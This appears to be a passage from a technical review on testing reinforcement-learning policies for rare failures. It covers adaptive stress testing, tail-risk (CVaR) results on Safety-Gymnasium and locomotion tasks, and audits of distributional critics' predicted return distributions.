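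Uesato and colleagues tested driving policies on simulated race tracks of different shapes and counted hitting a wall as failure. Their program drew many tracks at random, predicted the chance of a crash on each and ran only the one where a crash seemed most likely. For the median policy, it needed 5 episodes on average to find a crash, while random testing needed 1,000. The search took about a minute, plus five minutes to train the predictor, compared with 2.7 hours for random testing.

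Without probabilities, a search tends to return strange cases. Norden and colleagues complain that falsification often produces exotic scenarios that do not help engineers decide what to fix first. *Adaptive stress testing* addresses this by looking for the most likely failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as choosing the disturbances $x_1,\dots,x_T$ to

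$$\text{maximise}\ \ P(x_1,\dots,x_T)\quad\text{subject to the episode ending in failure.}$$

Taking the logarithm turns this probability into a sum over steps, so reinforcement learning can solve the problem by training a second policy, the adversary, to control the environment. At each step the adversary picks a disturbance, such as a sensor error. Less likely disturbances incur larger penalties, and an episode that ends without a failure incurs a large one. Over many episodes the adversary learns to cause failures using the most likely disturbances it can find. This method doesn't require access to the tested policy's internal workings.

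Researchers first used the method in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for near mid-air collisions between aircraft equipped with a prototype collision-avoidance system. It also introduces a version that looks for conditions in which one system fails and another does not, which a manufacturer could use to check whether an update made anything worse. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues found more failures, and likelier ones, than they did with the other methods they compared. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures in self-driving cars than a tree search did, and with less computation.

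The single most likely failure does not always belong to the most common kind. Suppose one sequence of events leading to a severe low has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 slightly different sequences leading to another kind of low have a probability of one in a billion each. The search returns the first sequence, but the second kind of failure is ten times as common overall.

### Insulin controllers with faulty sensors

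The glucose sensor is an obvious target when testing insulin controllers, since it is the controller's only source of information about the patient. *KnowSafe* (2023) reports a systematic set of such tests. The researchers froze the simulated readings, shifted them up or down, or forced them to their highest or lowest value, and in some runs they cut off the insulin. They combined three start times, three durations, seven starting glucose levels and 14 fault settings, giving 882 runs per virtual patient, or 17,640 for 20 patients.

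Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026), in *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, tested a learned controller called RL4BG. They simulated complete sensor failures and subtle, long-lasting errors, whether from natural causes or from an attacker. They conclude that abnormal sensor readings can make such controllers unsafe, and call for training methods that prepare controllers for such readings.

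In tests like these, researchers decide how often each fault occurs, so the share of bad results is not a failure rate. Suppose 20% of test runs with a frozen reading lead to a severe low. The fault adds 0.02 percentage points to the failure rate if sensors freeze this way in one of every 1,000 ten-day episodes, and 2 points if they freeze in one of every ten. An evaluator who doesn't know how often sensors freeze can still report the 20% as the risk to a patient whose sensor has frozen.

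### What a search can prove

Finding a failure proves that the policy can fail in the simulator under those conditions. It also sets a lower limit on the worst-case bound. If the search finds an episode with a cost of 400, the worst cost over the stated conditions is at least 400. But it doesn't show how likely the failure is, so it gives no information about CVaR.

A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence that failures are rare than the same number of ordinary episodes without one. The rule of three does not apply, because the program chose each test based on earlier ones instead of drawing it independently from ordinary use. Ten thousand attempts may all have tested similar, harmless conditions. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested their humanoids from every starting position that had led to a fall in training. One finished policy passed all of these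 tests but still fell from other positions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common falsification methods usually cover only a limited part of the conditions that cause failure.

A search that finds no failures still puts a bound on the risk if the evaluator knows what it covered. Suppose the only variable is the size of one meal, the evaluator tests every 5 grams, and each extra gram changes the lowest glucose by at most 2 mg/dL. Every meal in the range is within 2.5 grams of a tested one, so if the lowest glucose in any test is 80 mg/dL, no meal in the range can take it below 75. But someone has to establish the 2 mg/dL limit, and a learned policy may react abruptly to small changes. The number of tests also grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten variables and ten values of each, a full grid takes ten billion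 episodes.

### Judging whether a failure is plausible

The probability of the exact sequence of sensor errors that caused a failure is a poor guide to whether the failure is worth fixing. Suppose sensor errors are independent and normally distributed, and an adversary makes each of the 48 readings over four hours too high by half a standard deviation. Because each error is small, this sequence has a higher probability density than a typical random one. But the average of 48 independent errors would be at least that high in only about one in 3,800 such periods. Evaluators should therefore consider how common the harmful pattern is, in this case a persistent upward error, rather than how likely the exact sequence is.

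The answer also depends on the error model. If a badly calibrated sensor reads too high for hours at a time, the pattern is far more common than once in 3,800. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) points to published error models for particular Dexcom and Medtronic sensors, which an evaluator could compare with a simulated fault. It also notes that some insulin software changes its strategy when the sensor reports an error. A frozen reading that the pump would detect within minutes is less worrying than a slow drift that passes every check. Evaluators can better judge how much a fault matters by testing the policy together with its alarms and dose limits than by considering the fault in isolation.

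Testing another controller under the same conditions also helps show whether the policy is at fault. If every controller causes a severe low when the sensor reads 300 mg/dL all night, the case is a reason to improve the sensor. If the pump's existing algorithm avoids the low and the learned policy does not, the case counts against the policy.

To check whether a failure is a fluke, the evaluator can make small changes to the conditions, such as moving the meal by ten minutes, altering its size by a few grams and drawing new sensor errors. A failure that disappears with almost any change is improbable, while one that persists across a wide range may matter even if the original case looked odd. The evaluator can also use these variations as the test distribution for importance sampling, to estimate how common the failure is. Norden and colleagues did this with the failures that splitting had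 found. They trained a model to generate similar traffic scenes and reweighted the results, and the variance was about 100 times lower than with the same total number of ordinary simulations. The failures fell into four groups, based on whether there was sun or rain and whether the cars were travelling at similar or very different speeds. By the median likelihood of a failure, rain was twice as likely a cause as direct sunlight, so the engineers could decide which to work on first.

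## Benchmark experiments comparing mean and tail results

The invented 90/10 policy shows that a good mean can hide a bad tail, but experiments are needed to find out how often training produces such policies. Tetteh and Fleming looked for them in Safety-Gymnasium, a public set of simulated robot tasks that record reward and cost separately.

### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

In the navigation tasks, a small robot that can turn and drive must reach a goal (PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2) or press buttons (PointButton1) while avoiding hazards. Each step adds a cost of one for every rule the robot breaks, and the budget is again 25. Tetteh and Fleming tested five algorithms that try to keep the mean cost within a budget. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each add the penalty multiplier λ to a standard learning method, while CPO and FOCOPS build the budget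 into each policy update. Every final policy ran for 100 episodes, each with a new layout.

The table gives averages over training runs. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the mean cost of the 90 episodes outside the worst ten.

| Algorithm | Task | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Mean cost of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
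| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

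None of the nine results is tail-safe, since their tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight of them also exceed the budget on mean cost, which is enough to reject them without looking at the tail. Because CVaR is never below the mean, these eight had to fail the tail test too. On PointGoal1, the three algorithms with returns above 25 had a mean cost of at least 40 even in their better episodes.

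Only CPO on PointGoal1 fails in a way that the mean doesn't show. Its mean cost of 19 is within the budget, but its worst ten episodes average 139 and account for almost three quarters of the total cost. Its return was only about a ninth of that of the best algorithms, so few people would want to use it anyway. The figure of 19 is an average over three runs, and one of them may have exceeded 25.

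The highest tail cost, 455, comes from a single training run. Another comparison in the same paper used three runs of SAC-Lagrangian on that task and gave 475, so the result was probably not a fluke.

An older experiment shows more clearly how a mean can mislead. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) trained a similar robot to reach a fixed goal among fixed hazards, with a limit of 15 on the mean cost. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit with a mean of 14.3, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 was 141.8, so the worst tenth of episodes accounted for 99% of the cost. Plain SAC, which ignores cost, had a mean of 21.7 and a CVaR of 56.5. The constraint therefore lowered the mean by a third but raised the CVaR to two and a half times its value under plain SAC. These figures pool 300 episodes from three training runs, so the 30 worst could all come from one badly trained policy.

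Yang and colleagues then trained with a limit on the estimated CVaR instead of the mean. For α = 0.1, this reduced the tail cost to 14.3, but the return fell from 0.27 to −0.43. The mean cost fell to 1.4, a tenth of SAC-Lagrangian's. Under both policies, nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of outcomes, so a limit of 1.5 on the mean would have been equivalent to the CVaR limit.

### Stricter constraints in navigation

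Tetteh and Fleming tried to bring tail costs on the navigation tasks within budget in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. Thirteen runs used a learned prediction of whether the robot could still avoid a violation, either to set the penalty or to decide when to pursue reward. In four runs, the robot's input included the remaining share of its budget, and a penalty replaced the task reward when the robot exceeded that budget. Twelve runs set λ from the tail cost of the ten most recent training episodes. The other nine used a distributional critic to penalise actions with a high predicted tail cost.

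All these approaches failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming ran the full test on 17 of the PointGoal1 policies, including one trained without any constraint, and none was tail-safe. On PointButton1, the two approaches they repeated left CVaR between 200 and 420. They trained each configuration only once, but the pattern hardly varied.

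A robot can earn almost no reward and still incur a large cost. This may happen because a robot that no longer heads for the goal can get stuck in a hazard, where every further step adds to the cost. Plots of the worst navigation episodes are consistent with this explanation, although they come from a different algorithm: they show the cost building up over much of the episode. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that a penalty on hazards also discourages progress, but they did not isolate the cause.

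Some of the methods also had little information about the tail. With ten recent episodes and α = 0.1, CVaR is the highest of the ten episode costs. This is a very noisy signal for adjusting λ, and the ten episodes come from slightly different versions of the policy.

### Safe tails in locomotion

Tail control was much easier in four tasks where a simulated robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested their own algorithm, OQ-SAC, which penalises the average of the worst quarter of predicted costs and deliberately explores actions that might combine high reward with low cost. The table shows the two tasks on which the standard algorithms had the worst tails, which use the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each result averages three training runs.

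| Method | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah CVaR | Hopper return | Hopper CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,146 | 581 | 517 | 18 |
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC with a penalty on mean cost | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |

On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC eliminated the tail cost and achieved 91% of PPO-Lagrangian's return with half as much training. Here too, the mean would have been enough to reveal the standard algorithms' high costs, which averaged 308 and 548.

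The last row suggests that a tail measure was unnecessary in training. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the CVaR penalty with one on the mean cost, every run was still tail-safe. They also trained the standard algorithms with mean budgets of 10 and 5 instead of 25, with one run per setting. This produced a tail-safe SAC-Lagrangian policy on both tasks and a tail-safe PPO-Lagrangian policy on Hopper. But SAC-Lagrangian's return on HalfCheetah fell to 1,693, so the stricter budget reduced return more than OQ-SAC did. OQ-SAC uses a fixed penalty weight chosen for each task, which may account for part of its success.

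OQ-SAC did not help in navigation. None of the three algorithms was tail-safe on any of four navigation tasks, and no mean return exceeded 8. On PointPush1, where the robot must push an object, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204, while SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76. These are two more failures that don't show in the mean cost, but both algorithms had returns of about zero.

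### Why some tails are easier to control

Tetteh and Fleming propose that a tail is controllable when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. Over 200 test episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, another running task. Median returns in the safe episodes were above 2,900. On PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

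Part of this explanation is true by definition. If ten or more of 100 episodes exceed the budget, the worst ten all exceed it, and so does their average. A tail-safe policy must therefore be safe in at least 91 episodes, so its mean return depends mostly on the returns from those episodes. The experiments also show that the tested algorithms found such policies for running under a speed limit but not for driving among many hazards. A robot that runs too fast can slow down at any moment and still make progress, whereas a hazard may block a driving robot's way to the goal.

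The evidence for the explanation is also correlational. The tasks with a controllable tail were all locomotion tasks and those without one were all navigation tasks, so any other difference between the two groups could be responsible. Tetteh and Fleming therefore varied only the number of hazards in PointGoal1, training OQ-SAC once for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
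|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

The tail generally gets worse with more hazards, except in the run with two hazards. That run stayed within budget in 94 episodes, but the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116. No setting was tail-safe, so the experiment cannot show what makes a tail controllable.

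The run with one hazard is the paper's best example of a useful policy with a hidden tail failure. The policy had the highest return of the five, and its mean cost was almost certainly within the budget of 25, since the mean would have been only 26.6 even if all 90 safe episodes had cost the full 25. However, its worst tenth of episodes cost 1.6 times the budget, a much milder failure than those in the main comparison.

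### The price of a better tail

Robot experiments give only a rough idea of how much average performance a policy must give up to improve its worst outcomes, because training may not find the best policy for either measure. In a small enough problem, researchers can check every policy. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* for a machine with six levels of wear. In each period the owner either keeps the machine, at a mean cost of 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 depending on wear, or replaces it for 15. At the sixth level the owner has to replace it. Every cost also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

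With normally distributed costs, the policy with the lowest mean cost replaces the machine from the fourth level onwards. Its mean cost is 6.01 and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 15.47. The policy with the lowest CVaR waits until the sixth level, which raises the mean cost by 35% to 8.13 and lowers CVaR by 1.6% to 15.22.

The gain is so small because both policies replace the machine in more than a tenth of periods. Based on the transition probabilities, the first policy does so in 24% of periods and the second in 14%. The worst tenth of periods under either policy therefore consists almost entirely of replacements, which cost about 15. The second policy has a lower CVaR only because its worst tenth includes most of its replacements, even some cheaper ones, while the first policy's worst tenth contains only its more expensive ones. At α = 0.2, the CVaRs would be about 15.2 for the first policy and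 14.3 for the second. The difference would be larger because the second policy's tail would include periods without a replacement.

Giving the mean a modest weight reverses the choice. When Wang and colleagues minimised CVaR plus 0.3 times the mean cost, the best policy was again the one that replaces the machine from the fourth level.

Their CVaR also describes the cost of a single period after the machine has been running for a long time, not the total cost of an episode. Wang and colleagues point out that this measure does not distinguish isolated expensive periods from clusters of them. Over 1,000 periods, the two policies' costs would total about 6,010 and 8,130. Random variation is far too small to reverse that order, so the policy with the better tail for single periods would have the worse tail for whole episodes.

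In Wang and colleagues' other application, a simulated battery that stores renewable energy, the same policy out of 216 had both the lowest mean cost and the lowest CVaR, so a better tail does not always require a worse mean.

### A walking robot that improved on both measures

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, report gains in both mean and tail results. They trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in a simulator with flat ground. They trained one with PPO, a standard method that maximises the mean return. The others maximised the mean subject to a lower limit on CVaR, with α between 0.05 and 0.75. Zeng and Dixit then tested all the policies under eight conditions not included in training.

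The policy for α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean return and CVaR when the speed readings had a drifting error or joint commands arrived 0.05 seconds late. Low values of α also did best on rough ground and when the simulator pushed the robot. However, the policy for α = 0.25 did best when friction varied or observations were out of date, and PPO did best on a slope and when the strength of the joint control varied.

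These results do not contradict the machine example. In a fixed environment, improving the tail of a policy that already has the best possible mean can at most leave the mean unchanged. Both can improve if training stopped short of the best mean, or if the test conditions differ from the training conditions, as they did for the robot. Training with PPO on flat ground does little to encourage a cautious gait. When conditions change, such a gait can prevent falls, which lower both the mean and the tail.

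Tests on the physical robot show the same trade-off. Each policy had 15 trials per setting, but some reported success rates, such as 70%, are impossible with 15 trials and must be approximate.

| Setting | Measure | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | Success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat ground | Reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Ramp | Success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
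| Ramp | Reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Artificial grass over hidden cones | Success | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Artificial grass over hidden cones | Reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

On flat ground, the most cautious policy earned 22% less reward than PPO and did not succeed more often. On the ramp, most of its failures came from being unable to climb, which happened in 30% of trials, while PPO tended to lose its balance. With so few trials, the difference between 85% and 55% on the grass could be due to chance.

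Zeng and Dixit also built a program that tries the three policies in turn and increasingly selects the one with the highest average reward. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the best policy by that measure within about two minutes. On the grass, it ruled out the policy for α = 0.05 because of its lower average reward, even though that policy had stayed upright and followed commands most often. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the program does not account for risk, because it uses the same reward as the training.

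### Differences between training runs

Most of the Safety-Gymnasium results rest on three training runs per algorithm, which is too few to show that an algorithm reliably produces safe policies. If an algorithm produces an unsafe policy in one run out of five, there is still a 51% chance that all three runs will produce safe policies. Even when all three do, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the algorithm produces unsafe policies at most 63% of the time.

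Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe on a task only if every run is tail-safe, a test that is harder to pass with more runs. On Walker2d, OQ-SAC failed because one of its five runs had a CVaR of 28.3, while SAC-Lagrangian passed with three runs. Three OQ-SAC runs picked at random from the five would have had a 40% chance of passing.

The averages are also uncertain. SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR of 475 on PointGoal2 has a standard deviation of 111 across three runs. Tetteh and Fleming calculate this by dividing by the number of runs, which understates the spread in small samples. With that corrected, the 95% t-interval is about 140 to 810. The whole interval is far above the budget of 25, which supports the conclusion that the tail is unsafe, but it is too wide to establish that PPO-Lagrangian, at 297, or OQ-SAC, at 358, is any better.

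In 2019, Chan and colleagues proposed measuring the spread between training runs by the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the results, after smoothing out short-term fluctuations within each run. They also calculate CVaR across the final results of all runs, and separately across repeated episodes of one finished policy. Suppose nine training runs end with a score of 100 and the tenth with 0. The median is 100 and the interquartile range is 0, so neither reflects the failed run, while CVaR across runs at α = 0.1 is 0. With only three runs, however, this CVaR is just the worst result.

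*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) followed with a statistical critique of how the field compares algorithms. For this paper, other researchers supplied the individual runs behind their published results.

Evaluation practice still varies, partly because training times vary. Zeng and Dixit trained ten policies in simulation for each value of α, and each policy took about 15 minutes. Wang and colleagues repeated training 30 times on their small problem and reported 95% intervals. Their algorithm's final CVaR was 0.010 lower than a competitor's, with an interval from 0.023 lower to 0.004 higher, and they concluded they had not established an advantage. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* uses Chan and colleagues' interquartile ranges for training and CVaR over repeated episodes for the finished policies.

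A bad training run matters less when the resulting policy can be discarded before use. A developer who trains ten policies can discard the bad ones, provided that the tests are long enough to identify them. But if a device keeps learning after a patient takes it home, nobody can choose among runs, and the patient could get one as bad as the worst of the ten.

### Risk in training and risk in evaluation

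The tail cost can appear to be under control during training but not in complete test episodes, partly because of discounting. Tetteh and Fleming's algorithms trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so a cost 500 steps ahead hardly counts. Suppose one policy breaks the speed limit for the first 30 steps of a 1,000-step episode and another for the last 300, at a cost of 1 per step. Measured from the start, their discounted costs are 26 and 0.08, but their undiscounted costs are 30 and 300, so the ranking reverses.

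The program eventually takes the late violations into account, because the critic makes a new prediction at every step and the predicted cost rises as they approach. By then, though, it may be too late to avoid them. Discounting also reduces the total of a cost spread evenly over 1,000 steps to about a tenth, so a designer who limits the discounted total to 25 without rescaling allows an actual cost of about 250.

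A distributional critic's prediction also applies only to the current situation, while the evaluation covers all episodes. Suppose one layout in ten always leads to a cost of 100, the others cost nothing, and the robot can see which layout it has. The outcome is certain from the first step, so the critic's predicted CVaR equals its predicted mean, either 0 or 100. The predicted CVaR averages 10 over episodes, but the CVaR over episodes is 100. In this case, penalising the predicted CVaR is the same as penalising the mean. The navigation tasks have a new layout in every episode and may partly resemble this example, which would help explain why distributional critics did no better there.

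The critic's prediction can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues assumed that future costs follow a normal distribution, which understates CVaR for a policy like the 90/10 one. When Tetteh and Fleming used a critic with the same assumption on Hopper, with α = 0.1, the CVaR in test episodes averaged 180, seven times the budget. They kept the penalty weight fixed, whereas Yang and colleagues adjusted it during training, so the normal distribution may not be the only cause of the overrun.

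Some researchers use distributional critics without targeting the tail. In *Value Flows*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) model the full distribution of discounted returns and use its variance to decide which situations need more accurate predictions. Their main result is a 1.3-fold improvement in average success rates across 62 tasks.

Finally, the policy evaluated differs slightly from the one trained, because training programs add random actions to explore and evaluators usually switch these off. In a two-state example, Wang and colleagues' policies had a CVaR of 0.81 with the remaining random actions and 0.73 without them. Switching them off does not always help. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's runs with Ant, a four-legged robot, the return logged about two thirds of the way through training was 2,715. The final policy, tested without random actions, had a return of −628, though its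 CVaR of 6.1 was well within the budget.

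## Checking predicted outcome distributions against real outcomes

A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of future returns, so a developer could calculate CVaR from its output without running any test episodes. In the Safety-Gymnasium experiments, penalising the predicted tail often failed to control the actual tail. The predictions may have been wrong, or the tasks may have been hard. A developer can check the predictions directly by running many episodes from the same situation and comparing their returns with the distribution the critic predicted there.

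### How a critic learns a distribution

A distributional critic works backwards one step at a time, as an ordinary critic does, but with whole distributions instead of means:

$$Z^{\pi}(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r(s,a) + \gamma\, Z^{\pi}(S',A') .$$

Here $Z^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the random future return after action $a$ in situation $s$, $S'$ and $A'$ are the next situation and action, and $D$ means both sides have the same distribution. Suppose the critic predicts at 12:05 that the return will be −20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. With a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, its prediction for noon becomes −20.8 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise.

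Repeating this calculation for a fixed policy leads to the true distribution from any starting guess. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, recall the proof, in which each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. They measure the error by *Wasserstein distance*, which in its simplest form is the average gap between the outcomes of two distributions when they are paired in order from lowest to highest. The guarantee fails when the program also keeps switching to whichever action looks best, as *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026) points out.

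A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution, so the critic must simplify it. A *categorical* critic such as C51 uses a fixed set of possible returns and learns a probability for each. If the set is 0, 10 and 20 and a calculated return is 13, the critic assigns 70% of its probability to 10 and 30% to 20. This keeps the mean at 13 but gives a return that was certain to be 13 a standard deviation of 4.6. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues proved in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that this kind of learning converges, but the distribution it converges to still includes the effect of this approximation.

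A *quantile* critic fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It stores $m$ equally probable values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ and adjusts each after every step:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\big(\tau_i - \mathbf{1}\{r+\gamma\theta' < \theta_i\}\big), \qquad \tau_i = \frac{2i-1}{2m}.$$

The learning rate η is a small number, θ′ is one of the critic's values for the next situation, drawn at random, and the indicator is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. With ten values, the lowest has τ = 0.05. It moves up by 0.05η when the new target is at or above the current value and down by 0.95η when the target is below it, so it settles where 5% of targets are lower. The critic then represents the worst tenth of the distribution with a single number, and a failure with a 4% probability may not affect that number at all. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) explains that an *implicit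 quantile network* (IQN) avoids the fixed list by taking the level τ as an input.

Rowland, Munos and colleagues proved in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) that the quantile method also converges, though it may have more than one possible limit and none has to be the true distribution. Even the mean of the learned values can differ slightly from the true mean, according to *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023). An evaluator who averages the worst tenth of real episodes can use a formula for the standard error, but *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the sampling variability of learned quantiles as still poorly understood.

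### Chance and ignorance

A predicted distribution can be wide because differences in meals and sensor errors make outcomes vary, or because the critic has seen few similar situations and its values are still close to arbitrary. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. Dabney and colleagues state that their learned distribution is meant to describe only randomness in the environment. But Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in unfamiliar situations, errors in the quantiles also change their spread, so the spread reflects both kinds of uncertainty.

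Their remedy is to train two networks, A and B, from different random starting points and compare their quantiles $y_i$:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{ignorance}} = \tfrac12\,\operatorname{mean}_i\big(y_i^A-y_i^B\big)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{chance}} = \operatorname{cov}_i\big(y_i^A,\,y_i^B\big).$$

If network A predicts returns of 6, 10 and 14 and network B predicts 8, 12 and 16, the estimated uncertainty is 2 from ignorance and 10.7 from chance. B's predictions are higher than A's but have the same spread.

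Clements and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff. The route along the edge returned 4.8 on average, with a 5% chance of a gust blowing the walker off, while the safe route always returned 4. Over 30 training runs, a cautious program that used the covariance fell less often during training than one that used the spread of a single set of quantiles. The second program overestimated how random the returns were, so it took longer to learn that the safe route carried no risk.

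Any spread that both networks share counts as chance in the covariance. If the true return in the example were always 11, the estimate for chance would still be 10.7. Shared errors are likely because Clements and colleagues train both networks on the same targets, which come from a critic's predictions for the next situation. They acknowledge that the estimate of ignorance therefore covers only one step. An error in the prediction for 12:05 can pass into both networks' predictions for noon without making those predictions differ.

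Using more networks does not remove this problem. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a paper on electricity grids, measures uncertainty from ignorance by how far each critic's distribution lies from the average distribution, and uncertainty from chance by the average variance within each distribution. If all the critics predict a spread that real outcomes don't have, that spread still counts as chance. Dong and colleagues say they don't know how to separate the two kinds of uncertainty with their method.

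### An audit on three small games

Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, checked critics' predictions against real outcomes in situations where the predictions would affect a decision. He trained policies on simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. He did 33 training runs, 15 with the quantile critic QR-DQN and nine each with C51 and IQN.

The audit looks for predicted risk trade-offs between the two actions with the highest predicted means. It computes the *excess gap*, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two predicted distributions minus the difference between their means. Suppose action A always returns 5 and action B returns 2 or 12 with equal probability. The gaps between their returns are 3 and 7, so the Wasserstein distance is the average, 5. The means differ by 2, which leaves an excess gap of 3. The excess is positive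 because B's low return is worse than A's and its high return is better. If B returns 6 or 14 instead, the Wasserstein distance and the difference in means are both 5, so the excess gap is 0. B varies more than A but always returns more, so anyone who prefers higher returns should choose it, however cautious they are.

For each run, Prasad collected 2,000 situations, ranked them by the critic's predicted excess gap and picked 49 from different parts of the ranking. From saved copies of the game at these situations, he ran 2,000 episodes with each of the two actions, following the trained policy afterwards, and calculated the excess gap in the real returns. He counted a claim as refuted if the predicted gap was larger than the 97.5th percentile of bootstrap values for the real one. He counted a trade-off as confirmed only if the real gap was larger than the gaps that appear by chance between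 two halves of the episodes for a single action. A correction for multiple tests limited the expected share of false verdicts to 10%.

The table shows the share of claims refuted in the top 2% of each ranking, where the critics claimed the largest trade-offs.

| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

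In the other rankings, the shares were between 5 and 20%. After the correction, Prasad could not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 situations. In a fifth of the top-ranked Breakout situations for QR-DQN, the player had already lost the ball and all 2,000 episodes gave the same return, but the critic still predicted two wide distributions that crossed.

An audit may confirm nothing because it is too insensitive. To rule this out, Prasad built a ten-step corridor where he knew the answer. At each step the policy chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble with the same mean, and the size of every gamble is visible in advance. The audit confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 situations. In the other four, the gamble's size was zero, so there was no trade-off to find. The critic's predicted gaps correlated at 0.92 with the real ones. The audit also worked when Prasad reduced the gambles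 to between 0.05 and 0.4, about the size of the false claims in the games.

### Two errors that produced false audits

Prasad reports that his first two audits were wrong, in opposite directions. In the first, he copied the game with a standard command that also copied its random number generator. All the episodes from one copy had the same future, so the real distribution shrank to a single value and every claimed risk looked false. The program gave no error message, and he noticed only because a game with random events had become predictable. An insulin simulator could have the same fault if each restart repeated the same meals and sensor errors, so every copy needs a new random seed.

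The second error came from sampling noise. Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so their measured gap is above zero even when the true gap is zero. This noise floor shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. With 200 episodes per action in one Breakout situation, it averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 in one comparison out of 20. Prasad's second audit used a fixed threshold of 0.05 and confirmed two thirds of the claims, all because of noise. The final audit used ten times as many episodes, which lowers the floor by a factor of about three, and compared each result with the noise level for that situation.

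### Acting on the predictions

A critic might overestimate risks and still correctly identify the safer action. Prasad checked this in top-ranked situations where the real CVaRs of the two actions clearly differed. The table shows how often the safer action at α = 0.1 had the better predicted CVaR, and how often it had the higher predicted mean.

| Critic | Game | Situations | Chosen by predicted CVaR | Chosen by predicted mean |
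|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |
| C51 | Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% |
| C51 | Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% |
| C51 | Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% |

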